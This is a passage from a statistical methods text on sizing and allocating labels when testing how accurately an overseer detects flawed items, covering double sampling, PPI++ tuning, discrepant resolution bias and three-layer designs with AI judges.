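If the experimenter wants to show that an overseer exceeds a required accuracy of 77%, and expects its true accuracy to be about 82%, then Δ is 0.05 and n* is 461. With K = 0.34, the panel has to judge 361 items out of 1,000, 309 out of 10,000, or 304 if the supply of items is unlimited. The reduction from n* approaches 34%, consistent with Chen, Guo and Li's rule of thumb that having many cheap labels reduces the number of true labels needed by a fraction K. In their simulations at a fixed n, 10 to 20 unlabelled items for each labelled one were enough to achieve most of the gain.

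Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, works through a more favourable case, in which the AI judge has a K of 0.7. Matching the precision of 200 human reviews then takes 65 human reviews if the judge rates 2,000 items, or 100 if it rates 400. When K is only 0.1, extra ratings hardly matter. Matching the precision of 100 human reviews takes 95 with 200 judge ratings and 92 with 400.

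A small test may not be able to reach the desired power even if the panel judges every item. In the example, detecting a difference of three points instead of five would take about 1,280 panel verdicts, but there are only 1,000 items, so the experimenter would have to add more. Comparing overseers can also take many panel verdicts. If the two overseers in the running example differ by about five points, detecting the difference with 80% power takes around 480 panel verdicts out of 1,000 items, more than twice as many as the panel has given.

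These calculations need values for p and K before the panel starts work. If the pilot overestimates K, the panel's sample will be too small, so repeating the calculation with a lower K is sensible. A pilot on a weak overseer is particularly likely to overestimate K, because K tends to fall as the overseer improves.

### The cost of tuning on a small sample

In large samples PPI++ can't do worse than the panel's verdicts alone, because it gives useless labels a weight of zero. But the experimenter has to estimate that weight, λ, and the estimate is noisy when few items are checked. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, calculated the resulting loss of precision exactly for an unlimited supply of cheap labels. If both labels follow a normal distribution, PPI++ beats the panel's verdicts alone only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2), so K has to exceed 1/(n − 2). That threshold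 for K is 0.056 with 20 checked items and 0.005 with 200. If the cheap labels are pure noise, PPI++ increases the variance by a factor of 1 + 1/(n − 1).

Yes-or-no labels don't have such a simple threshold, but the loss is of similar size. For the post-stratified estimator, the loss comes from chance variation in how many checked items fall in each group. In the running example, this adds less than 1% to the variance with 200 checked items and about 10% with 20, so 20 panel verdicts are worth about 27 instead of 30. More groups increase the loss. If the labels are useless, two groups add roughly 1/n to the relative variance and four groups add 3/n.

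A more serious problem is that the usual standard error hides this loss, because it treats the estimated λ as if it were known. Mani and colleagues prove that when the cheap labels' mean and variance are known, the resulting variance estimate can never exceed the one for the true labels alone, even when PPI++ is in fact less precise. They tested this on protein data, using AlphaFold predictions that had a correlation of 0.81 with the true labels. With 20 true labels, the 95% intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time.

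*Cross-fitting* avoids this false confidence. The experimenter splits the checked items in half, estimates λ on each half, applies it to the other half and averages the two results. This makes the estimate unbiased, but each estimate of λ uses only half the checked items. For normal data and 20 checked items, the threshold for K rises from 0.056 to 0.125. On the AlphaFold data, cross-fitted PPI++ needed at least 20 true labels to beat the true labels alone, whereas the ordinary version needed 10.

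Large-sample planning formulas are also least reliable here. Chen, Guo and Li found that their power calculations were about 10% too optimistic with 20 true labels and very accurate yes-or-no predictions. Arawjo's software does not report a corrected result with fewer than 15 human labels, and Arawjo recommends at least 30 for each system under test. Even 30 may be too few for a very accurate overseer. If the overseer is right 98% of the time, a panel that checks 30 items will find no mistakes more than half the time, and λ then cannot be estimated from the data.

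An experimenter who has results from an earlier test can instead fix λ in advance. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the cheap labels are biased. Reusing an old λ is therefore much safer than reusing old error rates, provided the panel still checks a random sample of the new items.

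## How many items the panel should check

The power calculations above assume a fixed number of items and give the number of panel verdicts the test needs. An experimenter who hasn't yet paid for anything can choose both numbers. Suppose a single expert spends ten minutes on an item, while each of four panel members spends half an hour reading it and twenty minutes discussing it. A panel verdict then takes 200 minutes of expert time, so the cost ratio R is 20. If an expert label costs 1 unit, the running test's 1,000 labels and 200 panel verdicts cost 1,000 + 4,000 = 5,000 units, which could instead buy 250 panel verdicts and no expert labels.

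### Splitting a fixed budget

Write B for the budget in these units, so that N + Rn = B. The variance of the estimate is p(1 − p)[K/N + (1 − K)/n], and the factor p(1 − p) is the same however the experimenter splits the money. Lagrange's method adds the budget constraint, times a multiplier ν, to the part that matters:

K/N + (1 − K)/n + ν(N + Rn − B).

Setting the derivatives with respect to N and n to zero gives K/N² = ν and (1 − K)/(Rn²) = ν. At the best split, therefore, a little more money reduces the variance by the same amount whichever kind of label it buys. Equating the two expressions gives

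f = n/N = √[(1 − K)/(KR)].

The panel can't check more items than there are, so f is the smaller of 1 and this square root. Erdem attributes the rule to Tenenbein. The budget then covers N = B/(1 + Rf) expert labels and n = fN panel verdicts.

With K = 0.34 and R = 20, the best checking rate is √(0.66/6.8) = 0.31. At that rate, a budget of 5,000 covers about 690 expert labels and 215 panel verdicts, and the standard error is 2.29 percentage points. The split used in the running test gives 2.31, and spending the whole budget on 250 panel verdicts gives 2.42. The best split's variance is 11% lower than that of the panel alone. If a panel verdict costs 100 times as much as a label, the best rate falls to 0.14 and the reduction in variance rises to 24%.

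Putting the best f back into the variance shows where these savings come from. Relative to spending the whole budget on the panel, the variance is

[√(K/R) + √(1 − K)]².

As R grows, the first term vanishes and the ratio approaches 1 − K. The saving can therefore never exceed K, or 34% here, however expensive the panel is. For other checking rates, the variance relative to the panel alone is:

| Checking rate | R = 20 | R = 100 |
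|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.354 | 0.812 |
| 10% | 1.041 | 0.763 |
| 14% | 0.960 | 0.758 |
| 20% | 0.910 | 0.764 |
| 31% | 0.889 | 0.790 |
| 50% | 0.913 | 0.847 |
| 100% | 1.050 | 1.010 |

An experimenter may instead have a precision to reach and want to reach it as cheaply as possible. The best f is the same. If n* panel verdicts would be enough on their own, the double-sampling design needs

n = n*(1 − K + Kf) panel verdicts and N = n/f expert labels.

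Without expert labels, it took 461 panel verdicts to show that an overseer beats a required accuracy by five points. At R = 20, the cheapest design uses 353 panel verdicts and 1,133 expert labels, and costs about 8,200 in total instead of 9,220. At R = 100, it uses 326 panel verdicts and about 2,340 expert labels. The savings are 11% at R = 20 and 24% at R = 100, the same percentages as before, but now they are savings of money.

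### When expert labels are not worth buying

The expert labels pay for themselves only if √(K/R) + √(1 − K) is less than 1. Moving √(1 − K) to the other side and squaring gives K/R < [1 − √(1 − K)]². Since K is the product of 1 − √(1 − K) and 1 + √(1 − K), one factor cancels and leaves

R > [1 + √(1 − K)]/[1 − √(1 − K)].

Solving for K instead gives K > 4R/(R + 1)². At R = 20, K has to exceed 0.18, and at R = 100 it has to exceed 0.04. Here are the break-even costs for the quantities in the running example, and for the accuracy of the 98% accurate overseer described earlier:

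| Quantity to estimate | K | Labels pay if R exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| First overseer's sensitivity | 0.55 | 5.1 |
| First overseer's accuracy | 0.34 | 9.7 |
| Second overseer's accuracy | 0.19 | 19 |
| Difference between the two overseers | 0.16 | 23 |
| Accuracy of an overseer that is right 98% of the time | 0.07 | 55 |

These thresholds are high for a quick panel. If three experts each spend as long as the single expert and then vote, R is 3, and the labels are worth collecting only if K exceeds 0.75. By Dorner and colleagues' theorem, K is at most one half when the expert is no more accurate than the overseer, so in that case a panel verdict has to take at least 5.8 times as much expert time as a label. Double sampling therefore suits panels whose members read slowly, look things up and argue.

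The formula for f finds the best rate among designs in which every item gets an expert label, so it can't be used to decide whether the labels are worth buying. With K = 0.1 and R = 20, it gives a rate of 67%, but the resulting variance is 4% higher than the panel alone would give for the same budget.

### When the labels already exist

Often the single expert labels have already been paid for, perhaps because an earlier report used them to score the overseer. There is then no break-even condition, because the labels cost nothing more. They are worth using at any K large enough for their benefit to outweigh the small loss from tuning. If the 1,000 labels in the running test already exist and the experimenter has 4,000 left to spend, the experimenter should spend all of it on the panel.

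With a larger budget, the experimenter should buy only panel verdicts until the share of labelled items checked reaches the old rate. At R = 20, that rate is 31%, or 312 of the 1,000 items. After that, the experimenter should add new items and keep checking 31% of them. If no new items are available, the rest of the money can only go to more panel verdicts.

*Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) treats a similar case in the testing of robots and self-driving cars. Companies can replay their large stores of recorded drives in a simulator much more cheaply than they can run new road tests. The paper gives a formula for the smallest number of paired tests, each run both on the road and in the simulator, that matches the precision of a given number of road tests alone. By this formula, if an oversight experimenter needs the precision of 461 panel verdicts alone, K is 0.34, and expert labels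 already exist for 800 other items from the same population, then 352 panel verdicts are enough. The experimenter still has to get expert labels for the 352 items the panel checks.

### Taking the cheap label at face value

Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, also derive the best fixed checking rate for a budget, but for an untuned estimator, essentially plain PPI. Let V be the variance of the true score, p(1 − p), and M the mean squared error of the cheap one. For yes-or-no scores, M is simply the share of items on which S is wrong. Their rate is

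f = √[M/((V − M)R)],

or 1 if M is at least VR/(R + 1). Tenenbein's rule has the same form, with the unexplained variance (1 − K)V in place of M.

In the running example, V is 0.147 and the unexplained variance is 0.097, so the expert's labels explain 0.050. But the expert is wrong on 13.5% of the items, so M is 0.135 and V − M is only 0.012. Under the rule, at R = 20, the panel should therefore check about 75% of the items instead of 31%. If the expert were wrong on just over 14% and V stayed the same, the panel would have to check every item.

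Most of the difference comes from the items on which the overseer and the expert disagree. The untuned estimator predicts that the overseer is wrong on all of these items, but the overseer is right on 40% of them, so they contribute 0.22 × 0.40 = 0.088 to M. Predicting 0.40 for each of them reduces the contribution to 0.053. Changing the prediction for agreements from 1 to 0.94 barely changes M.

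Tuning affects the precision as well as the rate. For the same budget, the variance relative to the panel alone is:

| Checking rate | Without tuning | With tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 31% | 1.10 | 0.89 |
| 75% | 1.04 | 0.98 |

Without tuning the estimate, even the best panel-check rate below 100% is worse than buying no expert labels. An experimenter who puts the expert's raw error rate into the rule and tunes the estimate only afterwards saves 2% instead of 11%.

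Angelopoulos and colleagues avoid this in their experiments by calibrating the cheap ratings before applying the rule. They use Platt scaling, which fits a curve from the ratings to the probability that the true label is positive. With yes-or-no scores, this replaces S with 0.94 for agreements and 0.40 for disagreements. M then equals the unexplained variance, and their rule becomes Tenenbein's. They also tune the final estimate after collecting all the labels.

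### Choosing a rate without knowing K

The best share of items to check depends on K, which the experimenter can estimate only from panel verdicts, but a rough estimate is enough. If the experimenter checks x times the best share, the variance for a given budget exceeds its minimum by an amount proportional to x + 1/x − 2. At K = 0.34 and R = 20, checking half or twice the best share raises the variance by 6%, and for any K and R the increase from doing so is at most 12.5%. K is inside a square root in the formula for f, which further reduces the effect of errors in K. An experimenter who guesses K = 0.5 when it is actually 0.34 checks 22% of the items, and one who guesses 0.2 checks 45%. The variance is 1% to 2% above the minimum in both cases.

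Very low checking rates increase the variance most. At R = 20, the design has lower variance than the panel alone at any checking rate from 12% to 83%, but at 5% its variance is 35% higher. An experimenter who is unsure should therefore lean towards checking more items.

A wrong K can also lead the experimenter to buy labels that aren't worth their cost. If K is 0.1 but the experimenter plans for 0.34, the variance at R = 20 is 8% higher than it would have been with the panel alone. This loss is modest, but larger than the loss from choosing a slightly wrong rate.

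A small pilot is enough to set the rate. Suppose the panel first judges 50 random items, of which about 11 are disagreements. The estimated share of disagreements on which the overseer is right then has a standard error of about 15 points, so the pilot could easily give 25% or 55% when the true share is 40%. The corresponding estimates of K, 0.49 and 0.21, are far apart, but they lead to checking rates of 23% and 43%, and either rate raises the variance by only a little over 1% compared with the best rate. The experimenter can put all the items in random order at the start, give the panel the first 50, and continue down the list once the rate is set, so that the pilot's verdicts remain part of the random sample.

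In one set of experiments, Angelopoulos and colleagues use a larger pilot, in which the expensive rater judges the first 200 examples, and estimate everything the rule needs from those. They then make separate estimates from the first 200 and from the later examples, and average the two with more weight on the more precise one. In another experiment, they take the values from related data instead, using comparisons between other chatbots to plan a comparison of GPT-4 with Claude 2.1. Both approaches did better than using the expensive rater alone, and the gains were larger with the related data. In the running test, a pilot of 200 would use nearly all of the 215 panel verdicts the budget allows. Values from an earlier test use none of that budget, but they are likely to be too optimistic if the new overseer is better than the old one.

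Other researchers use pilots to decide which items to check as well as how many. Lee and colleagues estimate an AI judge's two error rates from a pilot, then divide the remaining human labels between right and wrong answers. *Optimal Multi-Wave Validation of Secondary Use Data with Outcome and Exposure Misclassification* (2021) simulates checking error-prone medical records in two waves, using a first wave of 200 patients to decide how to choose the rest. The resulting allocation was close to the one that full knowledge of the error rates would give, but less extreme. It was further from that ideal when the error-prone records contained little information, because the quantities the design needed were harder to estimate. *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (2026) studies an algorithm that keeps adjusting the allocation instead of relying on a single pilot. The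 algorithm is given each AI judge's cost but has to estimate how variable the judge's scores are.

### Scoring several systems at once

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, derive the same formula for AI judges and call it the square-root allocation law. They divide the variance into evaluation noise, which falls as the judge scores more answers, and calibration noise, which falls as the expensive rater labels more of them. The best ratio of expensive labels to cheap scores is

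√(cheap cost/expensive cost) × √(calibration noise/evaluation noise),

where both noises are per label. These correspond to (1 − K)V and KV in the double-sampling formula.

They also give a rule for checking a design after the fact. At the best split, the expensive labels' share of the variance equals their share of the spending. In the running test, 80% of the money goes to the panel, but the within-group part, which only panel verdicts can reduce, is 91% of the variance. The panel should therefore get more of the money. At a checking rate of 31%, both shares are 86%.

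Landesberg and Narayan apply the law to their own benchmark, in which GPT-5 is the expensive rater and GPT-4.1 nano, at about a sixteenth of the price, is the cheap one. With 1,000 prompts and 50 GPT-5 labels, calibration accounted for about 90% of the variance but only about 44% of the spending. Under the law, the best share of prompts to label with GPT-5 is 17%, far above the 5% they used. They defend the 5% on cost, because labelling that share ranked pairs of systems correctly 94% of the time at a fourteenth of the price of labelling everything with GPT-5.

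That may be precise enough, but labelling more than 5% of a smaller set of prompts would be a better use of the money. On their figures, about 480 prompts with 82 GPT-5 labels would cost the same as 1,000 prompts with 50, and the estimate would have about a quarter less variance.

If one calibration serves P systems, the best ratio of expensive labels to prompts grows by a factor of √P, because each new prompt needs P cheap scores while each expensive label improves the estimates for all P systems. For five systems, the ratio rises from 17% to 38%. This assumes that the calibration is valid for every system. In the benchmark, it failed for a chatbot instructed to confuse its users, overestimating the chatbot's quality by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. Landesberg and Narayan recommend testing the assumption with 50 to 200 expensive labels per system, which is another reason to budget for more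 labels.

When several overseers judge the same items in an oversight test, they share the expert's labels and the panel's verdicts, so only the cost of their own verdicts grows with their number. AI overseers are usually cheap to run, so adding more hardly changes the best share of items for the panel to check. It does make a larger total budget easier to justify, because every overseer's score benefits.

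Human overseers raise the best panel-check rate because their time adds to the cost of each new item. If each overseer takes as long over an item as the expert does, one overseer brings that cost to 2 units before the panel sees the item, and the best rate at R = 20 rises from 31% to 44%. Four overseers bring the cost to 5 units and the rate to 70%. With four, leaving out the expert and having the panel judge every item gives slightly better precision for the same money.

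### Spending everything on single labels

In *Don't Label Twice*, Dorner and Hardt (2024) give nearly the opposite advice. They consider an experimenter who uses a budget of noisy labels to find out which of two yes-or-no classifiers is more accurate. The experimenter can collect one label for each of many items, or several labels for each of fewer items and take a majority vote. They prove that, with a large enough budget, one label per item gives the best chance of picking the better classifier. For smaller budgets, they checked nearly five billion combinations of settings by computer and found no exception.

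If each label is correct with probability q, the expected gap between two classifiers' scores is 2q − 1 times the true gap. With q = 0.85, that factor is 0.70, and a majority vote of three labels raises it to 0.88, a 26% improvement. Using the three labels on three different items instead divides the chance error by √3, which improves the ratio of the gap to chance error by 73%. A majority vote of three can never increase the gap by more than 50%, so labeling more items is always better.

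Dorner and Hardt's reasoning also applies to a costly panel, which they don't consider. Suppose two overseers disagree on 17% of items and their true accuracies differ by five points, and an expert is right 85% of the time regardless of which overseer is right. A budget of 5,000 covers either 5,000 expert labels or 250 panel verdicts. The better overseer leads by six standard errors on average with the labels, but by only 1.9 with the verdicts. For ranking under these conditions, single labels are about ten times as efficient as the panel.

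The theorem, however, concerns only the order of the two classifiers. Their scores are still wrong, and the gap between them appears as 3.5 points instead of five. New items must also take little effort to add, which isn't the case if human overseers have to judge them. For every item, a randomly chosen labeller must be more likely right than wrong, so the theorem doesn't cover flaws that most experts miss. The labellers must also err independently. A panel that discusses an item can sometimes recognise a flaw that only one member noticed, which a majority vote would discard.

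Dorner and Hardt note that the theorem can fail if the errors in the labels favour the worse classifier. They call such cases unusual, but this is the most important exception for oversight. Suppose that, out of 1,000 items, only the better overseer is right on 100 and only the worse one is right on 60, so the better one truly leads by four points. The expert labels 60 of the first 100 correctly and 54 of the other 60, which is better than chance on both. The expert then sides with the better overseer on 60 + 6 = 66 items and with the worse one on 40 + 54 = 94. The worse overseer appears to lead by 2.8 points, and with 5,000 labels that lead would be about five standard errors.

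This could easily happen if one of the overseers is an AI system trained on the expert's labels, since it would learn to repeat the expert's mistakes. A milder form may be present in the running example, where the second overseer appears to share more of the expert's mistakes than the first does, and the expert's labels exaggerate its lead. Single labels are a good way to narrow down a long list of overseers developed independently of the expert. But if an overseer learned from the expert, only the panel can show whether its lead is real.

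## Checking some items more often, and adding an AI judge as a third layer

So far, every item has had the same chance of reaching the panel. To save the panel's time, experimenters often send it only the items on which the overseer and the expert disagree, and count every agreement as correct. Suppose the panel in the running example judges all 220 disagreements and finds the overseer right on 88 of them, the same 40% as in the random sample. Adding the 780 agreements gives an estimated overseer accuracy of 868/1,000 = 0.868 instead of 0.821.

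The extra 4.7 points are the items on which the overseer and the expert are both wrong, so the shortcut can only err upwards. Sensitivity suffers most:

| | Random check | Disagreements only |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw rate | 0.321 | 0.295 |
| Overseer's accuracy | 0.821 | 0.868 |
| Overseer's sensitivity | 0.688 | 0.784 |
| Overseer's specificity | 0.884 | 0.903 |

The shortcut counts about 36 flawed items as sound because both raters passed them. It would also give a perfect score to an overseer that copied the expert's label on every item, since there would be no disagreements to check.

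The FDA, which regulates medical tests in the United States, calls this practice *discrepant resolution* and advises against it. In its worked example, a new test and an imperfect older one agree on 211 of 220 people. A definitive test on the other nine shows that the new test was right about eight, which raises the apparent agreement from 95.9% to 99.5%. But the new test is right about only 96.4% of the 220 people, because both tests are wrong about seven of the 211. Its true sensitivity is 86.3%, while the revised table would give 97.8%.

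The FDA points out in its guidance that even a coin flip would raise the apparent agreement. In the running example, a coin flip would match the overseer on about 110 of the 220 disagreements, giving an accuracy of 0.89, higher than the shortcut gives with a real panel. The FDA says investigators must also check at least some of the agreements to get unbiased estimates. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, also reports that experts typically don't recommend the shortcut because of its bias.

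The disagreements alone show which of the two raters is more accurate, for the same reason as in the paired comparison of two overseers. The expert is right on 132 disagreements and the overseer on 88. Subtracting gives the expert a lead of 44 items, or 4.4 points of overall accuracy on the tested items. The FDA says that the size of such a lead can't be measured this way, which is true of the ratio of the two error rates and the gap in sensitivity, but not of the difference in overall accuracy.

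The shortcut also appears in AI evaluation. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash detect unsupported statements in news summaries. Two human adjudicators reviewed summaries where the two models and the original human label did not all agree. Atasoy and colleagues kept the original label wherever all three agreed, which was 83% of one data set and 85% of the other. The models' measured accuracy rose by 2.3 to 8.5 percentage points.

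Many of the original labels were probably wrong, since the adjudicators usually agreed with the models when both contradicted the label. But the new scores still count a mistake as correct when all three sources share it. The adjudicators also read the models' explanations before deciding, and when they couldn't agree, the label was set by a majority vote in which the two models' answers counted as two of the five votes.

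### Different checking rates for different groups

Disagreements do deserve more of the panel's attention, which is the sensible part of the shortcut. An experimenter can check them more often and still get an unbiased estimate, provided every group has a known checking rate above zero and items are drawn at random within each group. The post-stratified formula already accounts for the different rates because it weights each group by its share of all items.

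The weighting is essential, though. Suppose the panel checks 126 agreements and 74 disagreements, and the overseer is right on 94% of the agreements and 40% of the disagreements, as before. A simple average over the 200 checked items would be 0.74. Weighting the two rates by 0.78 and 0.22 gives 0.821 again.

To find the best checking rates, let W be a group's share of all items, n the number of its items that the panel checks, and σ the standard deviation of the true label (1 if flawed, 0 if not) within the group. If a share t of the group is flawed, σ = √[t(1 − t)], which is largest when half the items are flawed. The part of the variance that the panel can reduce is the sum of W²σ²/n over the groups. For a fixed total number of checks, this sum is smallest when one more check would reduce it equally in every group, that is, when W²σ²/n² is the same in all of them. So n is proportional to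 Wσ, and the checking rate, which is proportional to n/W, is proportional to σ.

Here is how the rule divides 200 checks among the four groups:

| Overseer's and expert's verdicts | All items | Share flawed | σ | Checks at equal rates | Checks at best rates | Best rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both "flawed" | 180 | 0.943 | 0.23 | 36 | 28 | 16% |
| Overseer "flawed", expert "sound" | 120 | 0.429 | 0.49 | 24 | 41 | 34% |
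| Overseer "sound", expert "flawed" | 100 | 0.636 | 0.48 | 20 | 33 | 33% |
| Both "sound" | 600 | 0.061 | 0.24 | 120 | 98 | 16% |

The panel should check disagreements about twice as often as agreements, but most of its checks should still go to agreements because there are so many of them. This lowers the standard error of the accuracy from 2.31 to 2.19 percentage points, the same gain as 25 more panel verdicts. Shifting even more checks to disagreements would raise the standard error, to about 4.3 points with 180 checks on disagreements and 20 on agreements.

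The best rates depend on what the experimenter wants to estimate. For the overseer's sensitivity, a flaw among the items it passed changes the estimate more than a flaw among those it flagged, so the experimenter must multiply σ by 0.69 for passed items and 0.31 for flagged ones. The best rates for the four groups, in table order, are then 9%, 19%, 40% and 20%.

The rule can also account for costs and stakes. In *"You" Is Not Toxic (2026)*, a paper on AI labelling of online comments, the best probability of checking an item is proportional to its weight in the final figure times σ, divided by the square root of the cost of checking it. If an item takes the panel four times as long as another, it should be checked half as often, other things being equal. The paper shows that if the experimenter already knows how likely each label is, no unbiased design with the same expected cost has a smaller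 variance, even one that chooses each check based on earlier results. Otherwise, early verdicts help estimate σ.

### How much unequal rates gain

The gain depends on how much σ varies. If the largest σ is r times the smallest, the best rates can reduce the within-group part of the variance by at most [(r − 1)/(r + 1)]². This limit is 11% when r is 2, 25% when it is 3, and 44% when it is 5. In the running example, r is about 2.1 and the reduction is 11%.

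Checking some items more often can help more when the overseer is very accurate. For the earlier overseer with 98% accuracy, σ is 0.06 among agreements with the expert and 0.30 among disagreements. When the panel checked both groups at equal rates, the expert's labels made 200 panel verdicts worth only 212. At the best rates, which send half the checks to the 164 disagreements, they are worth about 380. An expert whose labels add little to the estimate directly can therefore still be very useful for choosing which items the panel checks.

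Dorner and colleagues proved that, with simple random samples, an expert no more accurate than the overseer can at most double the value of the panel's verdicts. Unequal rates can also beat this limit. Suppose the overseer and the expert are each wrong on 50 of 1,000 items, but both are wrong on only five. Then 200 verdicts are worth about 300 with equal rates and about 570 with the best rates.

These larger gains depend on mistakes that the panel will rarely see. In the example with the 98% accurate overseer, only three of the 836 agreements are wrong, and a random sample of 100 agreements includes none of those three about two-thirds of the time. The estimate is right on average, but in most samples the agreements will look error-free.

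The experimenter has to estimate σ from a pilot. In the running example, a random pilot of 50 items contains about 39 agreements, and there is a 9% chance that the overseer is right on all of them. The estimated σ for agreements would then be zero, and under the rule the experimenter would check only disagreements. A minimum checking rate for every group prevents this. The minimum should not be very low, because at a rate of 2% each mistake the panel finds counts as 50 items and changes the estimate sharply.

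Ameur and colleagues simulated a two-wave design of this kind, with a minimum rate and a random pilot to estimate σ. Uniform checking had only 1.077 times the variance achieved with the best possible rates, so there was little room for improvement. With 20,000 items, the two-wave design had 1.076 times the best variance, which is practically no improvement. The ratio fell to 1.038 with 100,000 items and 1.018 with 500,000. An oversight test with a thousand items would have even less data for estimating the best rates.

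### A separate rate for each item

Groups based on two verdicts are coarse, because an item's length, its subject or the expert's stated confidence may also indicate how likely the cheap label is to be wrong. Angelopoulos and colleagues derive an "active" policy that gives each item its own checking probability, proportional to the square root of the cheap rating's expected squared error on that item. The policy always requests the expensive rating when uncertainty is above a certain level.

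They tested it on the comparison of GPT-4 with Claude 2.1 described earlier, again taking the settings from other chatbots' comparisons on Chatbot Arena. The expensive rating was a majority vote of ten Gemini 1.5 Flash judgements, and the cheap rater was a small Gemma model trained to predict those judgements. The active policy reached a typical error of five percentage points with about 40% of the budget the expensive rater alone would have needed. When the data included only the easiest and hardest quarters of the items, it needed about 50%.

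Much of that saving comes from using the cheap rater at all, so the active policy is better compared with random checking at the best fixed rate. Its advantage over that baseline was fairly small on the ordinary Chatbot Arena data and on a question-answering data set with human labels. It was largest on the version with only easy and hard items, where difficulty varied most. A policy that knew the cheap rater's actual errors would often have done much better, so poor estimates of uncertainty were part of the problem. Yes-or-no labels also limit the gain, because if the cheap rater is nearly always right, its expected error can't vary much between items.

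Noisy uncertainty scores can make such a policy unreliable. If a model is confidently wrong about an item, the panel is very unlikely to check it, and the item gets a very large weight if the panel does. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (Ma and Candès, 2026) therefore fits a smooth curve from the uncertainty score to the checking probability, instead of making the two strictly proportional. It chooses the curve that gives the smallest estimated variance for the quantity of interest within the budget.

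One test of OPAL used chest X-rays to compare the odds of an enlarged heart in patients above and below age 40. With expert labels for 10% to 20% of the images, the estimate was about as precise as one from nearly three times as many randomly chosen labels without predictions. OPAL also did better than uniform checking and the proportional rule, both of which used the same predictions. This case favoured unequal rates because the younger group was small and the comparison depended heavily on it.

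Plain random checking is good enough for most oversight tests of ordinary size. If σ differs by a factor of two or less between groups, the best checking rates reduce the within-group variance by at most a ninth, and a pilot may not estimate those rates well enough to achieve even that. A uniform sample also serves several purposes equally, whereas rates chosen for one overseer's accuracy are not the best for its sensitivity or for the next overseer. The estimates remain valid, though, if the experimenter records each item's checking probability. Unequal rates are worth using when the overseer is very accurate, and when earlier tests have already shown where its mistakes are.

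### An AI judge on every item

An experimenter can also add an AI judge as a third layer. The AI judge labels every item, a single expert labels a random part of those, and the panel labels a random part of the expert's items. Erdem worked out this design in 1984 and called it *three-phase sampling*.

The estimate chains the layers together. In Erdem's worked example, the cheapest classifier labels 500 units and calls 154 of them positive. The middle classifier labels 50 of the 500, including 17 of the cheapest one's positives, and calls 10 of those 17 positive too. The true classifier examines seven of these and finds all of them positive. This part of the estimate is

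154/500 × 10/17 × 7/7 = 0.181.

The middle classifier also labels 33 units that the cheapest one called negative, and calls five of them positive. The true classifier examines three of those five and confirms two, which adds 346/500 × 5/33 × 2/3 = 0.070 to the estimated share of positives. The true classifier found no positives among the units it examined that the middle one had called negative, so these add nothing and the estimated share is 0.251.

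Let N be the number of items the AI judge labels, m the number the expert labels and n the number the panel judges. Erdem's variance is then

p(1 − p)[K₀/N + K₁/m + K₂/n].

K₀ is the share of the variance in the truth that the judge's label explains, K₁ is the further share that the expert's label explains once the judge's label is known, and K₂ is the remaining share, which only the panel's label can explain. Without the judge, the formula reduces to Tenenbein's. To score an overseer's accuracy, the experimenter replaces each label from the judge, the expert and the panel with whether the overseer agrees with it.

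For a fixed budget, the best number of labels in each layer is proportional to √(K/c), where c is the cost of one label in that layer. Erdem's main example has 10% positives, a cheap classifier that is wrong 10% of the time and a middle one that is wrong 5% of the time, with independent errors. That gives K₀ = 0.39, K₁ = 0.42 and K₂ = 0.19. If the three kinds of label cost 10, 50 and 250 cents and the budget is $200, the best sizes are 295, 138 and 41. The formulas allow a comparison with simpler designs for the same $200:

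| Design | Variance relative to true labels alone |
|---|---|
| True labels alone | 1.00 |
| Middle and true | 0.95 |
| Cheap and true | 0.82 |
| All three | 0.72 |

### When the extra layer does not pay

Erdem also gives cases in which the third layer wastes money. If the two fallible classifiers are wrong 20% and 10% of the time instead, and the costs are in the ratio 1 : 10 : 50, adding the middle one raises the variance by 6% compared with using only the cheapest classifier and true labels. The three-layer design does worse when the costs are closer together. At a ratio of 1 : 2 : 6, its variance is 13% higher than that of true labels alone, even with the more accurate pair of classifiers. With 25% positives and a ratio of 1 : 1.25 : 2.5, it is 55% higher.

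The break-even rule for two layers also determines when the middle layer is worth including. The expert can remove a fraction K₁/(K₁ + K₂) of the uncertainty left by the judge. If a panel verdict costs R times as much as an expert label, this fraction has to exceed 4R/(R + 1)². At R = 5 the threshold is 0.56. The fraction is 0.69 in Erdem's main example and 0.49 in the example where the middle classifier raises the variance by 6%. At R = 20, as in the running example, the expert only has to remove 18% of the uncertainty left by the judge.

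Suppose an AI judge's label costs a hundredth of an expert's label and the judge alone has a K of 0.20 for the first overseer's accuracy, compared with 0.34 for the expert. Together they explain 0.40. With a budget of 5,000 units, the designs compare as follows:

| Design | Variance relative to the panel alone |
|---|---|
| Panel alone | 1.00 |
| Expert and panel | 0.89 |
| AI judge and panel | 0.82 |
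| All three | 0.78 |

The AI judge is less informative than the expert, but its labels are so cheap that it is the better choice for a single extra layer. Adding the expert then reduces the variance by only another 4%. The best three-layer design has about 5,650 judge labels, 565 expert labels and 219 panel verdicts. It requires the overseer to judge all 5,650 items, which is realistic for an AI overseer but probably not for a human one.

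An AI judge is much less useful if it makes the same mistakes as the overseer, which may happen if both are built on the same model. In the extreme case the two always agree, so their agreement gives no information about when the overseer is right, and K₀ is zero.

Several AI judges may be available at different prices. Cowen-Breen, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a "cascade" with the same structure as Erdem's design, in which cheap ratings help to estimate the average of more expensive ones, and those help to estimate the average of the true labels. Their own method doesn't require the layers to be nested, so an item can get any combination of ratings. The method uses the ratings' costs and correlations to calculate how many items should get each combination. They prove that if the correlations are known, no other method has a smaller worst-case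 error for the same budget. In three sets of experiments on evaluating language models, the method relied mainly on cheaper AI judges when the budget was small and used more of the expensive ones as the budget grew.

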